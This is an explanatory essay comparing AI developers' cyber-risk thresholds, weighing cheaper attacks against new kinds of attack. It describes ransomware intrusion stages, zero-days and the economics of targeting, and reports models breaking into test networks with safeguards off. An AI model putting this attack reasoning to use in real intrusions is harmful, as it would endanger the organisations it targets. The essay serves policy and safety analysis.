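# Should AI cyber risk be judged by cheaper, more numerous attacks or by new kinds of attack?

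## What separates a cheaper attack from a new kind of attack?

People who break into computer systems to steal, extort money or spy now use AI models for much of the work. A model can search a program for flaws, write code to exploit them, and write an email that persuades someone to open a file. Some models can carry out a whole intrusion with little direction. The companies that build the strongest models test them for these abilities, and several have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which describe the levels of ability at which the company commits to extra safeguards.

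There are two main views on when AI counts as a cyber hazard. Under the cost criterion, it does when it makes known attacks much cheaper, faster or more numerous. Under the novelty criterion, it does only when it enables attacks that were not possible before. The same model can therefore require safeguards under one criterion and not the other. Suppose a criminal gang breaks into five firms a month through flaws that became public a year ago, and a model then lets it break into five hundred. The cost criterion would have required the model's developer to put safeguards in place before release, but the novelty criterion would not, because the gang already knew how to carry out every one of those break-ins.

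The choice also matters to developers, because the safeguards use computing power and delay research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models High if they significantly increase existing threats and Critical if they bring a qualitatively new one. High requires safeguards before release, while Critical also requires them during development. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI's earlier models had gone no higher than High. In August 2026 the company began to suspect that its next model, Astra, was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that such monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and many research jobs stayed on hold until staff could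 move them to more secure environments.

### One break-in, from start to finish

Security specialists divide an attack into stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. To illustrate the stages, suppose that nine land surveyors keep their drawings and client files on one server. They work from home through a remote-access gateway, a device between the office network and the internet that lets in anyone with a valid username and password.

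The attacker begins with reconnaissance, scanning the internet and finding several thousand gateways of the same make, including the surveyors'. Weaponization means preparing the code that will get in and the ransomware that will follow it, a program that keeps files scrambled until the victim pays. In delivery, the attacker sends the code to the gateway (many other attacks use email), and in exploitation, the gateway runs it. Installation leaves behind a small program that survives a restart. Through command and control, that program collects instructions from a computer the attacker rents. In the final stage, actions on objectives, the attacker copies the client files, scrambles the server and leaves a ransom note for £40,000.

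The attacker got in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The gateway's login page sets aside room for a username of 64 characters and never checks the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one puts instructions there, which the gateway then runs. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers have used overflows since the 1980s. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what the attacker wants. In this attack, the exploit is the code that builds and sends the overlong name. If the surveyors had left the factory password on the gateway, the exploit would have been as simple as typing it.

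Suppose someone finds the overflow in January and keeps quiet about it. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainer doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. In March a researcher reports it to the gateway's manufacturer, which issues a public notice and a patch, an update that adds the missing length check. The flaw is now a known vulnerability, but it remains dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the patch, including the surveyors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI tools to increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems like theirs by 2027.

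Attackers in February and June would send the gateway the same overlong username, although no patch was available in February and the June victim had ignored one for three months. "Zero-day" therefore describes what the maintainer knows, not how clever or unusual the attack is.

The surveyors' office is a very soft target. A hardened target has strong, up-to-date and layered defences. If the office were hardened, it would install patches within days, require a code from a phone as well as a password, keep the gateway on a part of the network that cannot reach the file server, and pay someone to watch for unusual traffic. An attacker with a zero-day in the gateway would get through the outer layer but would still have to get past the other defences.

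Attacks vary in difficulty, and test networks give some idea of how much. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, builds simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, for models to attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares two of them. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through Zero Energy in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. However, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A bank with security analysts working overnight would be harder to attack than Zero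 Energy.

### Four meanings of "new"

The novelty criterion depends on the phrase "not possible before", which doesn't specify for whom or at what price. People use "new attack" to mean at least four different things.

An attack can exploit a new vulnerability with an old technique. The February break-in used a zero-day, a flaw known only to its finder, but the technique, a buffer overflow, was decades old. There is some reason to think that the zero-days AI finds often won't involve a new technique either. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018) forecast that attackers would use the historical patterns of old vulnerabilities to speed up the search for new ones. Flaws found this way will tend to resemble earlier ones.

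Brundage and colleagues describe a new technique for attacking a self-driving car's vision system. Someone changes a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a person still sees a stop sign but the car's software misidentifies it. This attack was impossible before machines interpreted images. Another of their examples, software that imitates a particular person's voice, is less clear-cut. They class it as a new threat because most people cannot mimic a voice convincingly. But a gifted mimic could always have committed the same fraud by telephoning the surveyors' bookkeeper in the senior partner's voice and asking for a transfer.

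An attack can also be new to one class of attacker even if others already use it. Spear phishing means sending a message tailored to one recipient, often while posing as a friend or colleague, to get money or information. Skilled fraudsters have done it for years. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that with enough automation, the attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. A gang with no English could then write a plausible letter to an English bookkeeper, which it could not do before. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) said OpenAI's coming models matter for this reason, because they could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out attacks.

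Finally, an attack can be new in its scale or price. The scan found several thousand gateways. A human crew would work through a few a week, starting with the owners who looked richest, so it would never reach a firm of nine surveyors. A crew with AI agents can try them all, using the same known vulnerability and old technique as the June break-in.

By the NCSC's account, the wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 was new only in this last way. The agency wrote that none of the weaknesses attackers were using was new, and that the tools gave them no capability beyond a typical attacker's reach (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools added speed, exhaustive searching and low running costs. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts a change in attackers' speed, scale and efficiency and little change in their goals.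 The agency's head, Richard Horne, still expected far more incidents, though someone who judged risk strictly by novelty could find these accounts reassuring. He attributed the expected rise to attackers' ability to find and use long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale, and expressly ruled out new ways of attacking as the cause, according to a preview of his speech (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

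The four meanings complicate the usual example for the novelty criterion, a model that finds zero-days. Human experts have found zero-days for decades, so a model that finds them is new only in that it does so for less money, or for people who lacked the skill. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and they count the labour that AI saves as a fall in the cost of attack. On a strict reading, then, much of what people call a new capability is a cheaper old one, and strict novelty would cover only new techniques and flaws that no human team would have found at any price.

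Zero-days are still worth treating separately because they are harder to defend against. Owners can respond to many attacks on known vulnerabilities by installing existing patches, but against zero-days they have only their other layers of defence, and the surveyors have none. This is true whether or not anyone could have found the same flaws before.

### The "net new" test

Meta and OpenAI both define novelty broadly in their frameworks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only outcomes that are "net new", and OpenAI uses a test of the same name to decide which kinds of risk to track. OpenAI says an earlier version of Meta's document influenced its criteria. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if it cannot currently be brought about "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with existing tools and without frontier AI. Meta's definition is nearly identical, but its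 comparison excludes all general-purpose AI.

Suppose that before AI a hired crew charged £10,000 to break into an office like the surveyors', and that a model cuts the price to £50. Breaking into a thousand such offices would then cost £50,000 instead of £10 million. Nobody without AI could hold a thousand small firms to ransom for £50,000, so the outcome is net new, even though an investigator at any one office would find nothing unfamiliar. On this wording, a large fall in cost is itself a kind of novelty, so someone who adopts the wording can't use the novelty criterion to dismiss cheap attacks.

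The comparison needs a baseline, meaning the tools, people and other models that an attacker is assumed to have already. The model's uplift is how much more the attacker can achieve with it than with the baseline alone. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as a baseline. If each year's model made a break-in a little cheaper than the last, no single release would look dramatic compared with its predecessor, but the savings would add up when measured against 2021.

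The test's weak point is that its result depends on how one describes the outcome. Nothing is new about the outcome "a small firm loses its files to ransomware". But if the description includes a price, an attack that is ten per cent cheaper counts as new, since by definition nobody could do it for that cost before. Neither company's test sets a minimum size for the fall in cost.

In practice other criteria do most of the filtering. Both companies also require a plausible causal path to the harm, and harm that is immediate or beyond remedy. Above all they require it to be very large. OpenAI's bar for severe harm is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If all thousand firms in the example paid the £40,000, the ransoms would come to £40 million, thousands of times too little. A cheap attack has no difficulty in qualifying as new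 under these frameworks. It has great difficulty in qualifying as severe, unless it happens on a vast scale or hits something vital. (The net new test also only selects the risks that a framework covers. How dangerous a particular model is depends on the thresholds, which have wording of their own.)

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between more attacks of existing kinds and new kinds of attack goes back at least to Brundage and colleagues. They predicted that, if defences did not keep up, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change the typical character of threats.

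Brundage and colleagues attributed the expansion chiefly to the efficiency, scalability and easy diffusion of AI systems. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if adding computing power or running more copies lets it do the task many more times. AI diffuses easily because software and research findings are much easier to obtain than hardware. As efficient systems spread, more people can afford to carry out an attack, and scalability lets those who already could attack more often. Together these changes make it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously not worth the effort, such as the nine surveyors. Brundage and colleagues added that AI could also make people more willing to attack, since it can hide their identity and put some psychological distance between them and their victims.

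In their account, new threats had two sources. AI might do things that people cannot do at all, such as steer every drone in a swarm at once. The AI systems that defenders adopt would also have weaknesses of their own, such as misreading a stop sign.

The line between expanding existing threats and creating new ones was unclear from the start. Brundage and colleagues classed mass spear phishing as an expansion, though they called it infeasible at the time of writing. Yet it also fits their summary's definition of new threats, which involve tasks "otherwise impractical for humans". "Impractical" partly refers to cost, so a job that would take ten thousand clerks could be considered either impossible or just expensive.

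The 2018 forecast's prediction about the character of attacks helps explain how cheaper attacks can become a new kind of attack. Attackers have usually had to choose between quantity and quality. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message and rarely succeeds, while spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour for each victim. If AI does that labour, attackers no longer have to choose, and the typical attack becomes well targeted. Each message is still of a familiar kind, but a defence that relied on most messages being clumsy stops working. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites the 2018 forecast for the broader claim that AI can change the risks of misuse in both kind and degree.

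Seven years after that forecast, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided the risks a little differently. They use "capability uplift" for better skills that let more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" for gains in scale and speed. A third category, "novel risks from autonomous systems", covers automated reconnaissance, automated social engineering (tricking people instead of machines) and agents that attack on their own. Brundage and colleagues had grouped the growth in the number of attackers and the higher rate of attack under expansion. Separating them is useful because they require different evidence. Capability uplift depends on whether a beginner can now do what only experts could, and throughput uplift on how many more attacks an expert can now run in a week.

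Rodriguez and colleagues argued that the main danger was AI sharply cutting the cost of the stages that used to hold attackers back. They tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the AI of the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at greater scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

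That verdict held only until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The price had also fallen. Thesis9 reports that the successor model GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

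## How do AI safety frameworks write cost and novelty into their cyber thresholds?

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026 under a definition it had published in April 2025. Other companies would have judged the same model by different definitions. Most of their frameworks cover both cheaper attacks and new kinds of attack, but the companies disagree about which calls for stricter safeguards, and they rarely specify how much cheaper an attack must become to count.

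The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyber thresholds that six of the industry body's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in force in January 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve such policies from a wider group of developers, including xAI's Risk Management Framework.

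Google DeepMind has changed its wording the most. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) covered attacks that automation makes cheaper, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gave a figure for the saving. The company dropped the figure seven months later in version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.1, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta, by contrast, added wording about cost in 2026. In the table below, the entries for Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta's first version follow the Forum's collection.

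| Document | Date | Cost wording | Novelty wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | None (a separate level covers amateurs who carry out severe attacks) |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | February 2025 | "Drastically" cuts the cost of attacking weakly defended organisations; cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" | None |
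| Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | September 2025, April 2026 | None; the test is "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or novel strategies against hardened targets |
| Meta, first version | 2025 | Widespread economic damage through scaled fraud and scams | Automated break-in to a network that follows best practice; zero-days exploited before defenders can patch them |
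| Meta, version 2 | 2026 | "Substantially lowers the barrier or reduces cost" of a very damaging attack; scams at much lower cost | Automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days, also at much lower cost |
| Microsoft | In force January 2026 | Medium: partly automates simple phishing and the choice of targets | High: new zero-day exploit chains, as an example; Critical: novel strategies against hardened targets |
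| Amazon | In force January 2026 | Automates the development and use of exploits | Helps a moderately skilled attacker find new, high-value vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, earlier policy | In force January 2026 | Enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | New zero-day exploit chains, as an example |

### Ranking new attacks above cheaper ones

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had Low and Medium levels as well as High and Critical. The company dropped the lower two in version 2 because it had not used them in its preparedness work.

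OpenAI rates a model High in cyber if it removes a bottleneck, meaning a step that limits how many attacks succeed or pay. One example might be the hours a skilled person needs to work through each victim's network. OpenAI gives two ways a model could do this. It could automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or it could automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. OpenAI describes the danger as a larger volume of existing attacks, enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. So High is a cost criterion, but the saving has to come at a step that was holding attackers back. A model that halved the price of writing ransom notes would not qualify, because gangs can already write as many as they need.

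A model that took a gang from five break-ins a month to five hundred would probably meet OpenAI's definition, even if the targets were small offices with unpatched gateways. One of OpenAI's two examples involves "reasonably hardened" targets, which these offices are not, but OpenAI introduces the examples with the word "including", so the definition can cover other cases.

A model can reach Critical in two ways as well. It can have the ability OpenAI reported in Astra, provided the zero-day exploits are "of all severity levels", or it can devise a novel strategy against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The consequences are also heavier. In version 2, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI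 was still using the 2025 definition when it gave notice in 2026 that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI justifies this ranking by saying that novel operations, such as those with new zero-days or new methods of command and control, are generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Unpredictability is a good reason, since defenders can't watch for a technique nobody has used or patch a zero-day. Scarcity is an odder reason. Zero-days are scarce largely because experts take so long to find them, and a model that found them on demand would end the scarcity. The harm would then come from having too many of them. OpenAI's definition of Critical, its top threshold, fits this reading and is partly about quantity, since it requires exploits of every severity in many systems rather than a single zero-day.

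In December 2025 OpenAI described High in different terms, without mentioning bottlenecks, scaling or volume. It said a model at this level could either develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Axios reported that the scores of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI was now planning as though each new model might reach High.

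The formal definition had not changed, and the Frontier Model Forum recorded the April wording as still in force a month later. But the December explanation brings High much closer to Critical, because both now include zero-days against well-defended systems. A model moves from High to Critical by finding more of them, in more systems, with less help. A model that only multiplied attacks on unpatched gateways would fit the April definition of High, but it is hard to fit into either half of the December explanation.

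Microsoft's four levels also give novelty more weight as they rise. A High model meaningfully helps attackers of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by discovering a new zero-day exploit chain (several exploits that work in sequence). A Critical model either helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-funded expert to use novel and effective strategies against hardened targets. The low-skilled attacker's methods need to be new only to that attacker, so a model can reach Microsoft's highest level without enabling a new kind of attack.

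The second version of Meta's framework rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that might end in catastrophe. It rates a model Critical if the model could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release setting, or if the danger arises while the model is still in development. "Uniquely enable" is a strict novelty test, because it requires that nobody could carry out the scenario without the model. However, the test applies to the scenario, and Meta's scenarios include how much the attack costs.

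### Anthropic's missing row

Companies separate known threats from new ones most clearly in biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It reaches the second if it can replace one of the world's leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred people), so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have stronger safeguards against novel weapons than against non-novel ones, enough to stop well-resourced groups as well as individuals. OpenAI similarly puts known biological threats at High and new ones at Critical.

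Anthropic's policy has no matching pair of thresholds for cyber attacks, and apparently no cyber threshold at all. Its other thresholds cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The policy in force in January 2026 did cover cyber attacks, and the table gives its wording.

Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic set out its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework sorts models into capability tiers for each risk. The announcement doesn't include the wording of the tiers, so it doesn't show whether they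 depend on cost or novelty.

Anthropic's rules for blocking individual requests show more clearly where it draws the line. Its Fable 5 model runs alongside classifiers, which are AI systems that detect and stop dangerous uses. Anthropic tries to prevent Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and it is more permissive about those that other models or tools can already find. This criterion defines novelty relative to rival AI systems, so the line moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, even if Fable 5 does not change.

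The same classifiers block ransomware, malware development and the automatic generation of exploits, even when the technique is familiar. Anthropic applies the novelty test only to finding vulnerabilities, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them. It does not apply the test to the uses it prohibits outright, most of which it judges to be far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

### The figure that Google DeepMind dropped

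Google DeepMind began in 2024 with two cyber levels. One of them, "cyber autonomy", applied to models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The company acknowledged that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but it was concerned that automation would make them much cheaper and allow attackers to run them at scale. This is about as pure a cost criterion as any developer has published, because the attacks it covers are not new.

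A model reached the other level, "cyber enablement", if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind rewrote both levels in terms of cost. A model now reached the autonomy level if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations, for example through full automation. The other level, renamed "cyber uplift", no longer referred to an amateur. It now applied to models that helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost, in money or other resources, by an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. If an attack on a regional power company cost a criminal group £2 million in wages, tools and time, a model would reach the threshold by cutting that to £200,000, but not by cutting it to £400,000. The company reasoned that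 fairly well-resourced attackers could then afford to hit critical businesses, government bodies and infrastructure more often. No other entry in the table gives a figure for the saving.

Neither level mentioned zero-days or new techniques. For both, Google DeepMind recommended fairly mild protection of the model's weights (the files that make up a trained model), at the second level of a security scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It argued that defenders' tools might improve along with attackers', so the net harm from a stolen model was unclear. A model at either level would also need a safety case before general release, which is a reviewed argument that its safeguards were good enough. The company considered that it might have to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but unlike OpenAI at its Critical level, it did not make a halt the default.

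Version 3.0 (September 2025) has a single cyber level. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.0 drops the factor of ten and the autonomy level, which was the only level written with small, poorly defended victims in mind.

Google DeepMind has not published a specific reason for the change. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said only that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The list of past changes in version 3.1 includes the date of version 3.0 but no description of it.

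In the same revision, the company rewrote its biological and chemical level around the same phrase about expected harm, replacing a reference to a "mass casualty event". That looks more like a general change of approach than a judgement against using cost in cyber. One of the company's thresholds for AI research still depends on whether a model can automate the work of any of its research teams at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic uses a similar test, in which the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. One plausible explanation is that companies know what their own researchers cost but don't have such figures for ransomware gangs.

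Even without the figure, cost still counts indirectly, because expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, and cheaper attacks can happen more often. Suppose an attack would do £5 billion of damage and happens once every twenty years, so the expected harm is £250 million a year. If a model makes the attack so cheap that it happens every two years, the expected harm rises to £2.5 billion a year, although the technique is the same. But someone now has to estimate how much harm a fall in cost would cause. The Frontier Model Forum notes that thresholds set directly on risk are hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. It still classes Google DeepMind's as a capability threshold, but the new wording has much the same weakness, and an outsider would find it harder to check than a claim about a factor of ten.

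The surveyors' case fits the new wording less well. The phrase "high impact cyber attacks" seems to describe each attack, not the total, and a £40,000 ransom is not high-impact by any national standard. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These seem to suit ransomware that hits thousands of small firms. Google DeepMind set one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might undermine human control, but none for cyber, though it may add more.

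Even where tracked levels exist, they may be hard to apply. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes them but criticises the company for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. For cyber, version 3.1 kept the same threshold definition and changed only the recommended security, which now includes extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

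### Cost inside the definition of a new attack

The first version of Meta's framework described three outcomes to prevent. The first was a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a corporate network defended to best-practice standards, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. The second was the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days (previously unknown flaws) before defenders could find and patch them. The third was widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

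In version 2 of its framework, Meta rewrote the break-in outcome in terms of cost. It now covers an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, where AI has substantially lowered the price of the attack or the barrier to it. The victim's security need only be typical for an organisation of its kind. A hospital with ordinary hospital security would count, although it would probably have failed the earlier best-practice condition. This makes the threshold easier to reach, but the new harm requirement makes it harder, because the first version did not require the break-in to cause casualties or losses.

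The zero-day outcome is still separate, which suggests that Meta regards it as a different kind of danger. But the scenario beneath it concerns flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. The model has to find and exploit them for "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without frontier AI. By this definition, a human team could find all of these flaws, but the model makes the work cheaper or faster. The one-month minimum excludes flaws that experts could find in a week, however cheaply the model finds them.

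Meta attaches the same condition about cost or time to its break-in and fraud scenarios, so all three scenarios depend on a saving, but it does not quantify "significantly". The fraud scenario, which is unusual among these frameworks, covers long scams in which AI chooses the victims, wins their trust over many messages and moves the money. Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or some other cyber element.

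A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it enables a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive operations, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Although the vulnerabilities must be new, the ability to find them only has to be new to that attacker. Amazon compares the model's help with what other publicly available research and tools provide. The threshold does not cover helping an expert who already finds such flaws to find ten times as many, even though that expert might do more damage.

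METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes the most explicit comparison with human costs, though it is a template for an imaginary developer and not a company's policy or METR's own recommendation. A sample cyber tier in the August version covers models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR proposes testing for this with hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours, and a model passes if it succeeds in half its attempts. The test does not quite match the definition, because it measures how hard a task is for people and leaves out what the model costs to run. A model could pass while using £20,000 of computing on each challenge, far more than an expert would charge for a day's work.

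### Lower barriers and many attackers

METR based its template mainly on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers should manage the most serious risks from their models. The template defines cyber offence as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems and infrastructure. A model can add to these risks by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. The definition mentions neither price nor novelty. A large fall in cost could still meet it, because lack of money can be a barrier to entry just as lack of skill can. But the word "sophisticated" makes it doubtful whether many simple attacks on unpatched gateways would count. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe risk tiers like those in the template, so developers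 have to set the exact thresholds themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum found its members converging on two tests: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack on its own. Both combine cost with novelty. The Forum describes help for beginners as a meaningful cut in the expertise, resources or time they need, and the last two are costs. It calls full automation a critical leap in capability, which suggests novelty, but explains the leap in terms of quantity. Human attackers have limited hours, while autonomous systems could run without a break against many targets at once and might overwhelm defenders.

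The companies agree most on zero-days. Nearly all of them treat the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker, and the Forum sees it as a notable jump from exploiting known weaknesses. Several also refer to well-protected targets. But the companies have not settled what counts as "state of the art" security, or how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Each developer decides for itself, so two companies with identical wording could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

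The Forum also notes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, even though they may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. Google DeepMind's 2025 cost threshold was another, because the company justified it by what a model could save fairly well-resourced groups.

The Forum leaves open whether a threshold should consider what a model does for one attacker or for all attackers together. Suppose a model enables 2,000 beginners to each break into one small office a month. Together they make 24,000 break-ins a year, though no single beginner is very dangerous and no single break-in is a disaster. A test of whether one person with the model could cause a catastrophe would miss this harm. OpenAI's April 2025 definition of High comes closest to covering this case, because it refers to the volume of attacks rather than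 the power of any one attacker. Google DeepMind's current wording could cover it too, if the company added up the expected harm from all 2,000 beginners.

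## How does a lower cost per attack change who gets attacked?

For years the nine surveyors had some protection because a criminal skilled enough to break in could earn more elsewhere. Cheaper attacks weaken that protection. How much they weaken it, and for whom, depends on simple economics that security researchers worked out before anyone could use a language model in an attack.

### When an attack pays

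An attacker who wants money will attack a target if the expected takings exceed the cost. Let p be the chance that an attack ends in payment, V the amount the attacker then collects, and c the marginal cost, which is the cost of attacking one more target once the tools and infrastructure are in place. The attack is worthwhile when

pV > c

Suppose one in twenty attacks on offices like the surveyors' ends in a £40,000 ransom payment, so each attack brings in £2,000 on average. A gang that pays a hired crew £10,000 per attack loses an average of £8,000 each time. If an AI model does the same work for £50, the gang makes an average profit of £1,950, even though the ransom and the offices' defences haven't changed.

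Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the same condition as expected gain minus cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and the gain is averaged over all attempts, including failures. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, also rejects the common assumption that online attacks are practically free. If any attack cost nothing, criminals would aim it at everyone all the time, and spam would swamp all other internet traffic.

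The condition applies to one more target. It leaves out fixed costs, which the attacker pays once however many targets follow, such as finding the overflow in the gateway and writing the exploit. If the fixed cost is F and there are N similar targets, the whole campaign pays when

N × (pV − c) > F

If F is £100,000 and the gang makes a profit of £1,950 per office, it needs to attack 52 offices to cover F. If only 30 firms own that make of gateway, they are safe from this gang, even though each would be profitable to attack once the exploit existed.

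Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a similar calculation to explain why criminals concentrate on popular software. Exploiting a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than exploiting one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. AI could lower both the fixed cost of attacks, which would mainly expose people who use unusual software, and the marginal cost, which would expose people who have little to steal.

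### Why most careless people go unharmed

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their total cost, C, grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people less than doubles the cost (C(2N) < 2C(N)). Phishing is the standard example. Once the infrastructure is in place, sending 10 million emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. In a non-scalable attack, doubling the number of people doubles the cost (C(2N) = 2C(N)), because every victim takes fresh work. A fraudster who researches one firm's bookkeeper before telephoning has to start again with the next firm.

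A lower cost per attack lets an attacker reach far more people for the same money. Herley considered a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who spent an hour on each person, with the time valued at the minimum wage, would reach 386 people.

Targeting people individually improves an attacker's odds. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of recipients fell for generic phishing emails and 72% fell for targeted ones. But a 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for reaching 900,000 times fewer people, so a targeted attacker needs victims with far more to take than average and a way to identify them. Few people qualify, since by Herley's figures only 1.8% of Americans have above-average wealth. Nearly everyone else receives only mass-produced attacks.

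The spammer could not afford to tailor the emails either. The campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Herley calculated that even if tailoring raised the success rate 4.5 times, it would have to cost less than $0.00002 per email to be profitable, which is less than any human labour costs.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why most people who use a pet's name as a password come to no harm. Suppose 1% of customers use their dog's name as their bank password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than that account is worth. Careless customers are safe because the attacker cannot identify them without paying to investigate every customer.

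That safety depends on how much it costs to investigate each person. At 10p each, investigating a million people costs £100,000. At a thousandth of a penny each, it costs £10, which makes the one account worth finding.

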